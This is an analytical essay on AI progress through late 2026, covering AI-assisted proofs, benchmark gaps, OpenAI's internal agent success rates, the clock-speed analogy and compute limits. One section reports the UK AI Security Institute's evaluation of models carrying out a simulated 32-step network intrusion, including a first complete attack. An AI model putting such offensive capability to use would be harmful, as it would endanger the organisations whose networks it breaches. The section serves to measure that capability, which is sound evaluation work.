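Outside experts have since accepted another OpenAI result, on Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The proof puts the theory on a firm mathematical footing, which is the first half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Five physicists convened by OpenAI checked the Lean version against the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied it matched, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written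 proof, which OpenAI had not yet shared.

The Yang–Mills proof is a new result, but it extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, thinks that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s.

Computation played a larger part in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, announced in September. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and wrote 130 billion tokens. It cites an outside estimate that a customer would have paid between several million and about ten million dollars for this work. The proof covers the version of the problem in which an outside force drives the fluid, and independent review was still incomplete in late September.

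### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. If true, it would tightly constrain how the prime numbers are distributed. In August 2026 an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove it. The model coordinated about 60 subagents and wrote about 31 million tokens. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that it failed to prove the hypothesis but showed that more than 66 per cent of these zeros lie on the line, up from a previous best of about 42 per cent.

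On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written in 17 million lines of Lean, that he had developed with an internal version of Claude. He said that he steered the project towards a promising approach and that Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

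The verification is unusually strong. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis. Several proof checkers accepted it, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. Anthropic staff and Claude then cut the code to about 76,000 lines, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo found no errors in the shorter version, as Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports.

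Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a six-page account of the proof's main ideas on 2 December, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). But International Business Times quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard as saying that no human yet fully understands the proof.

No earlier system had come close to a full proof, and the checks don't depend on trusting Anthropic. But it's unclear how much of the success was due to the model, because the August attempt had no expert to guide it and may have used a very different amount of computation. A fair comparison would give the August model the same mathematician and the same amount of computation. It's also unclear from the proof whether Anthropic had found a new training method or had improved the old ones.

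### A simulated network attack

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 linked steps. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. With a larger budget, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps but never completed the attack. In April, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts.

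The rate of complete attacks rose from zero to 30 per cent, while progress measured in steps continued to climb steadily, much as Schaeffer and colleagues would predict. Larger token budgets explain part of that climb, but Mythos also beat Opus 4.6 with the same number of tokens. The institute built and ran the test itself, so the result doesn't depend on Anthropic's own claims. However, Anthropic may have trained its models on other security exercises, and the simulated network had no defenders trying to stop the attack. Completing the attack is a new result, but it isn't evidence that the model could break into a well-protected company.

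### What the newest models still do badly

Evidence about models' weaknesses goes out of date quickly. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that a limitation measured on one model is evidence only about that model on that date. For example, the models that Stanford HAI reported were poor at reading analogue clocks have since had several successors.

There is some firm evidence about the models of autumn 2026. Of the 68 Erdős conjectures, 51 were still open at the end of October, and Astra settled only about 3 per cent of the list, at $300 per conjecture. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in ARC Prize's Standard harness on games that people can solve completely, which suggests that it is still poor at deciding what to write down for later. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks on only about a quarter of its runs at ordinary engineering tasks in unfamiliar code.

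OpenAI's unreleased model often writes unclear mathematics. Mihalis Dafermos, an expert on the mathematics of black holes, told Quanta Magazine that several of the model's papers in his field were too vague to count as proofs. Chaim Goodman-Strauss found new ideas in its paper about tilings but called the paper "unnecessarily difficult to read".

It is less clear how well models choose worthwhile questions. In November, models designed AI tests for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. But Infobae reports that some of the questions in OpenAI's manuscripts are so specific that several mathematicians suspect the model posed them itself. OpenAI did not respond when asked about this.

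The second half of the Yang–Mills problem, the mass gap, also remains open. Witten knows of no earlier work like Balaban's that a model could build on there, and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". Such guesses have a poor recent record. A week before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis around 2035, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

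## Do the gains show up in everyday work?

The gains are clear to people who give models long and difficult jobs, especially programmers and AI researchers, but people who ask a chatbot simple questions notice far less improvement. Even inside OpenAI, agents working alone still fail at more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, down from more than three-quarters in March. Performance at work can therefore improve quickly while still lagging far behind the benchmarks.

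### Why a better model can feel the same

In December 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI was increasingly finding that better models made little difference to the average ChatGPT user. Shakeel Hashim relayed the report in Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) and was not surprised, because existing models could already suggest a film or name the oldest president. He thought the year's advances were most noticeable in coding agents, which most people never use.

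Someone who asks a model five simple questions a day, and gets good answers to 97 per cent of them, would see about one bad answer a week. A new model that halves the failure rate would reduce that to about one a fortnight, a change few people would notice. The new model might also solve hard problems that its predecessor always failed, but this user never asks about them.

Blind comparisons on harder requests show a large difference between older and newer models. For GDPval, a benchmark OpenAI introduced in September 2025, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience designed tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a report for a police chief on buying new rifles. Expert graders then compared a model's work with a person's without knowing which was which. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, the win rate of OpenAI's models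 rose from about 10 to 35 per cent in a year. The graders didn't compare the models with each other, but if the results combine the way chess ratings do, the newer model would beat the older one about 83 per cent of the time.

GDPval's prompts contain everything the model needs, which is rare in real jobs. Models seemed to do worse in occupations where people build connections over time or have to work out what a client wants. Lee points out that goals may also change during a project, and that people may disagree at the end about whether it was done well, which also makes such work hard to train for with reinforcement learning.

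The way researchers choose test tasks also makes progress look faster than it is across work as a whole. In a January note, METR (2026) says that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within one or two years. This leaves out the easy requests that models have handled for years and the work that still looks far beyond them, so the tests focus on the tasks where models are likely to improve soon.

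The same note reports that time horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on seeing the screen. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* asks why billions of people still do so many tasks that take an hour or less, such as writing emails. It suggests that the main reason is probably that METR's estimates apply only to particular kinds of work.

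Progress can still be fast where horizons are short. On WebArena, which tests agents on realistic websites, the success rate rose from 15 per cent in 2023 to 74.3 per cent in early 2026, according to VentureBeat's (2026) summary of Stanford HAI's survey.

### The cost of checking a model's work

Anyone who delegates a task to a model also has to check the result. Suppose a task takes a person an hour, and the person does it from scratch whenever the model fails. The table shows the average total time the person spends, excluding the time to write the request.

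| Model's success rate | Total time with a 15-minute check | Total time with a 40-minute check |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 61 minutes | 86 minutes |
| 46% | 47 minutes | 72 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes | 52 minutes |
| 95% | 18 minutes | 43 minutes |

If checking takes 15 minutes, raising the success rate from 23 to 46 per cent turns a slight loss of time into a saving of about a fifth. If checking takes 40 minutes, the person is still slower at the higher success rate than they would be working alone.

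This may be why a modest improvement sometimes feels sudden. In January the software developer Simon Willison called GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 an inflection point. He thought the models had improved only incrementally, but enough to cross "an invisible capability line" and handle much harder coding problems (Willison, 2026). This is one programmer's impression, but it is consistent with the arithmetic.

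Code that passes automatic tests can still need a lot of checking and repair. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues (requests for fixes or new features) from two large open-source projects. Human maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent's code passed the tests written for the original human solution 38 per cent of the time, but METR judged none of it ready to merge into the project. Common faults were missing tests, poor documentation and bad formatting. METR estimated that repairing the code that passed would take 20 to 30 minutes on average, or about a third of the time a person needed for the whole task.

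METR offered this as part of the explanation for a slowdown in its randomised trial of AI tools. Experienced developers in the trial took 19 per cent longer when they were allowed to use AI, even though many of the tasks took people about an hour, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour. The developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, so users' impressions are weak evidence of either a plateau or rapid progress.

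Both studies used tools from early 2025, and 15 of the 18 issues came from a single project. The studies are good evidence that test scores overstated how useful models were then, but they can't show whether the overstatement has shrunk since. Researchers would have to repeat the review with newer models to find out. Even if the share of passing code that needs repair has stayed the same, developers would still have benefited as test scores rose.

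### OpenAI's figures for its own researchers

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often coding agents completed, on their own, the research tasks that OpenAI staff gave them. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks that would take four to eight.

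Researchers set these tasks in the course of their work, so OpenAI had to estimate how hard each task was and whether the agent had succeeded. Its September report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), describes an earlier version of the method. An AI agent examined the tasks and classified each as a success or a failure if it found evidence of the outcome, and OpenAI left out the tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The time bands are also estimates, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes, whereas METR timed people on many of its tasks.

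Leaving out uncertain outcomes could make the published success rate too high or too low. If agents succeeded at 40 tasks out of 100, failed at 47, and 13 outcomes were unclear, the published rate would be 46 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 53 per cent. The September figures also counted tasks on which a researcher had stepped in to help. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention. The November figures count only unaided successes, so the two reports' rates aren't directly comparable.

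Success varied greatly with the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's examples with others from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026). Some categories are broader than others.

| Kind of work | Estimated success without help |
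|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference (running finished models) | 25% |

Agents did worst at inference code, even though engineers can test it by running it, so ease of checking doesn't fully explain this ranking. Such code has to work within a large existing system, and a lack of context may be a bigger obstacle here than a lack of clear answers.

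Because of these differences, the average success rate can also rise without the agents improving. Suppose researchers gave agents only monitoring and inference code work, with monitoring making up 20 per cent of the total. At the rates in the table, agents would succeed 36 per cent of the time. If monitoring grew to 60 per cent of the work and the rate for each kind stayed the same, the average would rise to 57 per cent.

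OpenAI warns that part of the reported improvement may come from such changes, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). OpenAI's September report suggests that some of these changes raised the average success rate and others lowered it. Between January and August, researchers used agents notably more for technical help and monitoring, which had the highest success rates. They also began to delegate longer and higher-level tasks, which would have lowered the average. Giving the same tasks to the March and October agents would show how much the agents themselves had improved.

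OpenAI's researchers seem to find the agents valuable. iXBT reports that agent use rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an increase since May, according to Infobae. At list prices, the median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day in October, 62 per cent more than in September. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them.

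In one survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model. However, the comparison wasn't blind, and the researchers worked for the company that makes the models.

Heavy use of agents doesn't prove that research is moving faster. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that OpenAI hasn't shown that research output grew in proportion to the hours agents worked. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had much more computing power by then. According to TechRadar, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct. Researchers also told OpenAI that agents still lack good judgment about what to study. Pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with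 Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

### Naam's comparison with the forecasts

These figures are part of Naam's evidence against extrapolations of METR's chart and similar forecasts. Naam writes that some of those forecasts have AI completing, by next year, tasks that would take a person years. He compared them with OpenAI's data and with figures Google had published on internal use of Gemini 4 Argon. For METR's time horizons, he used estimates based on ECI scores.

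The table shows how many times longer each predicted horizon is than the one Naam calculated from the companies' internal work, all at 80 per cent success. *AI 2027*, in the second row, is a 2025 scenario in which AI soon takes over its own development.

| Source of the prediction | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| ECI score of the matching model | 33 | 41 |
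| *AI 2027* | 111 | 114 |
| ECI frontier on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

Dividing 26.7 hours by the multiples in the last row gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. A rough check, fitting METR's S-shaped curve to OpenAI's two published success rates, supports the OpenAI figure. The fit treats the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric midpoints of the two bands. The table shows the results.

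| Horizon implied by OpenAI's success rates | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| At 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

Naam's case is strong on the level of performance. Even at 50 per cent success, OpenAI's agents in October fell short of the three hours that GPT-5 had reached on METR's tasks 14 months earlier. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI estimated its task lengths and its researchers chose what to delegate. But METR had found 40- to 100-fold gaps between kinds of work, so a large gap between benchmark tasks and internal research is plausible.

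A short horizon on internal work is weak evidence of a plateau. If the benchmark horizon doubles every four months and stays 33 times as long as the internal one, the internal horizon is about 20 months behind and growing just as fast. If Naam is right that OpenAI's internal horizon is growing more slowly than the forecasts, the gap is widening.

The rough fit supports his view at 80 per cent success but not at 50 per cent, where the horizon doubled about every five months, only a little slower than METR's recent trend. In May Marcus complained that 50 per cent was a low bar and that nobody had data at 95 or 99 per cent. People who need dependable help have good reason to care more about the higher success rates. On this evidence, the length of task that agents complete about half the time grew quickly, while the length that they complete reliably hardly grew.

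But the 80 per cent figures are sensitive to small errors in the published success rates, because they come from extending the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of about a quarter of an hour. If October's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks had been 48 per cent instead of 46, the 80 per cent horizon would have been 26 minutes, double the March figure. A change in the mix of tasks could easily shift the rate by that much, so these figures can't establish that the tasks models complete reliably have stopped getting longer.

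In an addendum, Naam addresses three objections, one of which is that the ECI may not be the ideal measure for this comparison. The objection has some merit, because the 26.7-hour prediction is far above METR's own trend. If the 80 per cent horizon had doubled every four months from Claude Opus 4.5's 27 minutes in November 2025, it would have reached only a little over two hours by September 2026. That would still be about 11 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so the choice of measure affects the size of the gap but doesn't remove it.

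Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because, he says, it has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Such a lead might help explain the multiples of 133 and 177, which use the best model available, but it can't explain those of 33 and 41, which compare each company's internal results with a prediction for the matching model.

The remaining objection is that some tasks may be impossible, so no agent could reach a high success rate. If 15 per cent of OpenAI's tasks were impossible at every length, an agent's success rate on the others in October would have been 54 and 41 per cent in the two bands. Repeating the rough fit with those rates raises the 80 per cent horizon from 16 minutes to 34, which would halve the gap but not close it.

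Naam's November essay has drawn few published replies. Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* answers a critic who cited the rapid growth of METR's horizons and the ECI as evidence that transformative AI is close. It uses Naam's chart to argue that such graphs can mislead. Noah Smith, who had published Naam's September essay on his blog, was agnostic about a sudden take-off but thought AI was improving so quickly that the question might matter little in practice. Naam doesn't dispute the speed, and in the September essay he expected "incredibly rapid AI progress by the standards of nearly any other technology".

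## How well does the clock-speed analogy fit language models?

The clock-speed analogy describes OpenAI's progress in 2024 and 2025 fairly well, because its base models barely improved while reasoning brought large gains. It fits 2026 badly, because OpenAI's base models started improving again and some of the largest gains have come on long chains of dependent steps, the kind of work that multicore processors helped least.

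### Who uses the comparison

Sam Altman made an early version of the analogy in April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4. Landymore's *Bigger, Not Always Better* quotes him as saying that the focus on parameter counts reminded him of "the gigahertz race in chips in the 1990s and 2000s". According to The Decoder's *Large language models*, he added that the clock speed of a phone's chip is almost irrelevant today, even though the chip is far more powerful than older processors. He expected the era of giant models to end and OpenAI to improve its models in other ways.

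VentureBeat's *OpenAI chief says age of giant AI models is ending* discusses a less flattering explanation, a shortage of graphics processors. Aidan Gomez, who runs OpenAI's rival Cohere, thought the real reason was that developers had made models larger than necessary. OpenAI still released another giant model, GPT-4.5, less than two years later.

Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) developed the comparison furthest in *Scaling Laws*, which the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis published a month after the first plateau reports. They pointed out that anyone who judged processors by clock speed would think there had been no progress since the 2000s. They expected pretraining to become one source of improvement among several, alongside reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and synthetic data (training text written by models). Because these gains add up, overall progress could continue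 even if pretraining slowed.

People who bring up clock speeds mostly do so to argue that progress has moved elsewhere. Sceptics more often bring up Moore's law or the history of hardware. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPTs are maxed out* says that scaling laws, like Moore's law, only described what was working at the time. Soon after GPT-4's release, Brian argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that AI owed much of its progress to parallel hardware, and that some of the gains from it could happen only once. He thought AI progress was slowing or about to slow, and that its main sources would stall within ten years. The later rise in Epoch's index counts against his view that progress was slowing, but the ten years are not yet up.

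In August 2025, a commenter called heywoods on the forum Hacker News compared language models with Intel's move to dual-core chips, without firmly taking a side. The commenter thought language models were probably near the limits of their current methods, but saw an important difference in that engineers knew multicore processors were coming, whereas nobody knew what would follow the transformer.

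The comparison appears mainly in blog posts, forum threads and executives' remarks, and some versions seem to borrow from others. The unsigned web note *Scaling Laws Open New Dimensions When Old Ones Stall* calls the parallel "exact" and repeats SemiAnalysis's figures about Meta's data and YouTube's videos. Academic papers more often borrow only Amdahl's law from the clock-speed story and use it to study teams of AI agents.

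### How the parts match up

Altman compared clock speed with parameter count, SemiAnalysis compared it with pretraining, and the unsigned note compared it with pretraining loss. The table compares it with base-model quality, which is closest to the subject of the plateau argument.

| Processors | Language models | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Clock rate | Base-model quality | Poorly: one stayed flat, the other recovered |
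| Work per cycle | Algorithmic efficiency | Well in kind, but efficiency has grown much faster |
| Extra cores | Parallel attempts or agents | Fairly well for agents that divide a job, poorly for repeated attempts |
| Serial share of a program | Work that nobody can split or delegate | Well at any one time, but the share can shrink |
| Specialised circuits | Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Fairly well, but the training may help with other tasks too |

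The first pair also matches an input, clock rate, with a result, base-model quality. Training compute is the closer match for clock rate, since a better training recipe multiplies its effect much as more work per cycle multiplies the effect of a faster clock. Training compute has not stalled. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) says the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Base-model quality is more like single-thread performance, which kept rising slowly after clock speeds stopped.

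Algorithmic efficiency resembles work per cycle because users benefit without changing anything. *When will language models be good enough?* (Raffel, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which means efficiency grows 2.8-fold a year. Work per cycle grew only about 9 per cent a year between 1986 and 2003. But the two rates are in different units, and under a power law with b = 0.05, a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency lowers the reducible loss by only about 5 per cent.

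Engineers adopted extra cores partly to save power, but extra agents usually make the work less efficient. According to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, Claude's multi-agent research tool uses 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent. Users may still find the extra tokens worthwhile, because several agents can try different strategies and together handle more text than one model can.

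Repeated attempts at a problem are less like CPU cores than agents that divide a job are. Making eight attempts at a proof raises the chance that at least one is right, but it doesn't finish the proof eight times sooner, and the chance rises little if the attempts all tend to make the same mistake. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), named after the finding that people pull less hard on a rope in larger groups, proposes a formula for how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence. Researchers estimate its two parameters from a small pilot. If one of them, β, is close to zero, that number has a hard limit, but if β is above zero, extra agents still add something.

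When agents divide a job, the part that can't be done in parallel limits the speedup, as Amdahl's law describes. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) tested teams on coding, data-analysis and graphics tasks that were 90, 50 or 20 per cent parallel. Under the law, the speedup can't exceed 10, 2 or 1.25 times respectively, however many agents join. Teams generally gained more on the highly parallel tasks, as the law predicts, although the results depended on the model.

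Parallel agents can even be slower than one agent working alone. *SquidAgent* (2026) attributes part of the slowdown to the time each agent spends working out a task's conventions and assumptions, which a single agent does only once. Suppose a job takes one agent 60 minutes, including 10 to understand the code. If five agents each spend 10 minutes understanding the code and split the other 50 minutes of work equally, they finish in 20 minutes, three times as fast, but use 100 minutes of agent time instead of 60.

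Agents also coordinate in ordinary language, which is more ambiguous than the signals between processor cores. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) therefore adds a term for coordination losses to Amdahl's law. If coordination wasted half of the agents' effort, 16 agents would speed up a job that is 90 per cent parallel by 4.7 times, compared with 6.4 times for 16 perfectly coordinated cores.

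The last row of the table compares training models for particular tasks with building chips for particular tasks. Both bring large gains in a narrow area. But SemiAnalysis says that training on mathematics and code also makes models better at general reasoning, whereas a chip designed for matrix arithmetic doesn't make a computer better at anything else.

### A research project that people must partly do themselves

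Amdahl's law also applies when people have to do a fixed share of a project. If that share is f and AI does the rest k times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1/(f + (1 − f)/k).

| Share that people must do | AI does the rest 10 times as fast | AI does the rest 100 times as fast | AI does the rest instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 25% | 3.1 times | 3.9 times | 4 times |
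| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |

Suppose people must spend 25 days of a 100-day project choosing the question, judging the results and deciding what to do next. If AI does the other 75 days' work ten times as fast, the project takes 32.5 days. A further tenfold speedup of the AI saves less than a week.

The answer depends heavily on f. Nobody knows its value for knowledge work, according to the LessWrong post *AI's most important number has never been measured*, and it probably varies widely between fields. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, supposes that AI could help with about 30 per cent of what holds up commercial aviation, which would limit the speedup to 1.4 times. Manufacturers would still have to build prototypes, test them physically and satisfy regulators. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, lists similar delays in science, such as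 legal agreements between universities, hiring and peer review. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* applies the same reasoning to automated AI research in the *AI 2027* scenario.

Amdahl's law may be too pessimistic about research because researchers can change how they work, whereas a processor can't rewrite a program to avoid its serial part. If writing code became a thousand times faster, researchers might run many small experiments in place of some large, slow ones. They also do some tasks only because the results are worth the time they take now, and could do less of them if they became the bottleneck.

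Another reply comes from the computer scientist John Gustafson, who pointed out in 1988 that people with more processors tend to attempt larger problems. Suppose a week's research takes one day of human judgment and four days of work by agents. With ten times as many agents, the same project would take 1.4 days, making it about 3.6 times as fast. But if the team kept the agents busy for the full four days, it would do 41 days' worth of work a week instead of 5, or 8.2 times as much.

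That works only if one day of human judgment is still enough for the larger project. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) assumes that it isn't, because specifying the work, checking it and correcting errors all grow with the size of the task. In this model, human effort never settles into growing more slowly than the task. The important question is therefore whether people must check more as agents do more. In mathematics, Lean can check millions of lines and leave an expert to confirm the statement being proved, but research that needs human judgment throughout can't be checked this way.

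The share of work that people must do can also fall as models improve, and this may have begun in OpenAI's pretraining research. If that share falls from 25 to 10 per cent, the maximum speedup rises from 4 times to 10 times. Adding processor cores doesn't change a program's serial share, so the analogy doesn't cover this possibility.

### What the analogy predicts

The clock-speed analogy failed its clearest test at OpenAI, if the company's loss figures are right, because its base models started improving again after progress stalled. Under the analogy, they would have stayed roughly as good as they were.

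Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* helps explain why OpenAI expanded post-training before paying for a much larger pretraining run. Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. At that ratio, a tenfold increase in post-training raises total compute by only 9 per cent. A second tenfold increase raises it by 82 per cent, and a third multiplies it by 5.5. Expanding post-training was therefore cheap at first. Transformer quotes Bob McGrew as saying that pretraining was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up". The clock-speed analogy doesn't fit this delay, because chip designers had no such choice about clock speeds.

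Google may not have had a pause. When it released Gemini 3 in November 2025, its research vice-president Oriol Vinyals credited both better pretraining and better post-training, and saw no limits to further progress ahead, according to Tunguz, a venture capitalist. Tunguz also says that the model had the same number of parameters as Gemini 2.5. If so, Altman's version of the analogy fits better than the others, because a model can improve a great deal without getting larger. But Vinyals was promoting his employer's product, and Google has not published a loss series like OpenAI's.

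The analogy also predicts that most new gains will come from parallel work. Some gains have come this way, such as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which used about 10,000 agents. But the most important change of 2024 was longer reasoning, which is serial. Each token in a chain of thought depends on the ones before it, so a longer chain is like running one core for longer. Most of OpenAI's other mathematical results came from a procedure that used a few hours of computation for each result.

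The analogy predicts the smallest gains on tasks that can't be divided, which is almost the reverse of what happened. METR's time horizons grew rapidly, even though many of the longer tasks consist of dependent steps. Users noticed much less improvement on simple questions, which a company can easily spread over thousands of machines. The prediction does hold for adding agents to a fixed model, as the experiment with teams found. It fails for better models because small gains in accuracy at each step make much longer tasks possible.

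These failures come from a difference in what the two technologies improve. A slow processor can run any program that a fast one can, given enough time and memory, but a weak model may keep failing at a task however long it runs. A 10 per cent rise in clock speed produces nothing really comparable to the sudden jump in usefulness that Willison described.

### Is there anything like a power wall?

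Clock speeds stopped rising because of physical limits on transistors that money could not remove. Language-model developers mostly face shortages that make the next step slower or more expensive, so progress is more likely to slow gradually than to stop within a few years as clock-speed growth did.

Training compute grows fivefold a year, but according to Epoch's dashboard, each dollar spent on AI chips buys only 49 per cent more performance every year. Training costs therefore rise about 3.5-fold a year. Raffel cites leaked documents that put OpenAI's training costs at roughly $10 billion. If those costs grew at the same rate, they would pass $1 trillion in less than four years.

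Chip supply is growing more slowly than the computing power used in the largest training runs. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and runs don't get longer, the largest run's share of the world's AI chips will double every year. A share of 5 per cent would reach 80 per cent in four years. Long before then, developers would have to slow the growth of their training runs, divert chips from serving customers or find more efficient methods.

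Electricity limits the size of individual sites. Today's largest AI data centres use almost a gigawatt, roughly enough for a million American homes. The largest known one, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing power of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. At that rate, the largest site's computing power would grow a little over twofold a year, again well below fivefold. Companies can spread a training run over several sites, as Patel and colleagues said OpenAI and Google were planning to do in 2024, but that makes the engineering harder.

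Larger projects take longer to build. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that the longer build times would slow the growth of compute, because investors want to see what one project earns before they pay for a much larger one. It also estimated how long each kind of expansion takes.

| Investment in compute | What holds the project up | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
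| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About half a year |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building an advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of delay. OpenAI then had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch estimated that the delays would push this back to about 2035.

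The estimate is rough. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and Epoch accepted that the effect could be smaller than it thought. Companies could also keep increasing training compute fivefold for another year or two by using a larger share of their chips for training. On its November 2026 dashboard, Epoch still says that the main trends appear set to continue through 2030, which is more optimistic than the 2025 argument. But the dashboard's fivefold rate is an average since 2020, so a recent slowdown would take time to show up in it.

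Human text comes closest to a fixed limit, since nobody can order more of it. *Slowdown After 2028* projects that it will run out around 2029, about when funding can no longer keep up without an enormous commercial success. After that, repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute would take until about 2050. SemiAnalysis was more hopeful because YouTube alone receives 720,000 hours of new video a day and models can write training data. Synthetic data works best where a program or a strong model can tell good examples from bad ones, so it may relieve the shortage more in code and mathematics than elsewhere.

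Language models also depend on chips that have physical limits. According to Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end*, the newest transistors cost more than older ones, and their price is back to its level of around 2005. In The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Tim Dettmers of Carnegie Mellon University argues that moving data to and from memory limits progress. Dan Fu of the University of California, San Diego, replies that developers still waste much of the performance of their existing chips. Both may be right, since better software can bring gains for years without removing the physical limit.

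METR's tentative view that nothing major would hold Anthropic back within 12 months doesn't contradict these forecasts. Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, so much of the capacity that will open in the next year is already under construction. The delays Epoch describes and the shortage of text would matter more later. METR saw internal data that other forecasters didn't, but it had little confidence in its finding. Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The finding is some evidence that Anthropic won't hit a major bottleneck soon, but it is almost no evidence about 2029.

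### Airliners, cars and programming languages

Raffel compares language models with airliners, using a parable from a talk by Maciej Cegłowski. In the mid-1960s, Boeing treated the 747 as a secondary project while it worked on a supersonic airliner. Airliners had been getting faster for years, and people expected that to continue. Sixty years later, most airliners still resemble the 747. Halving the time of an Atlantic crossing was not worth the expense and noise of supersonic aircraft.

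Raffel thinks demand may be too weak to justify better language models even if engineers can build them, as happened with supersonic airliners. His reasons are that each improvement costs much more than the last and that many people already have what they need. Someone who wants a taco recipe, for example, doesn't need a model that can settle Erdős conjectures. He also describes Willison giving Claude Fable a simple interface bug to fix. The model built a whole system for running the program and taking screenshots before it changed two lines of code. Raffel suspects a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better.

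Unlike the clock-speed analogy, this explains why many ChatGPT users barely notice when models improve. It also fits the rapid improvement of small models. Raffel cites many reports that recent open-weight models can do useful coding on modest home computers, with results close to those of the closed frontier models of late 2025. Aircraft makers similarly stopped pursuing higher speeds but kept trying to make better aircraft.

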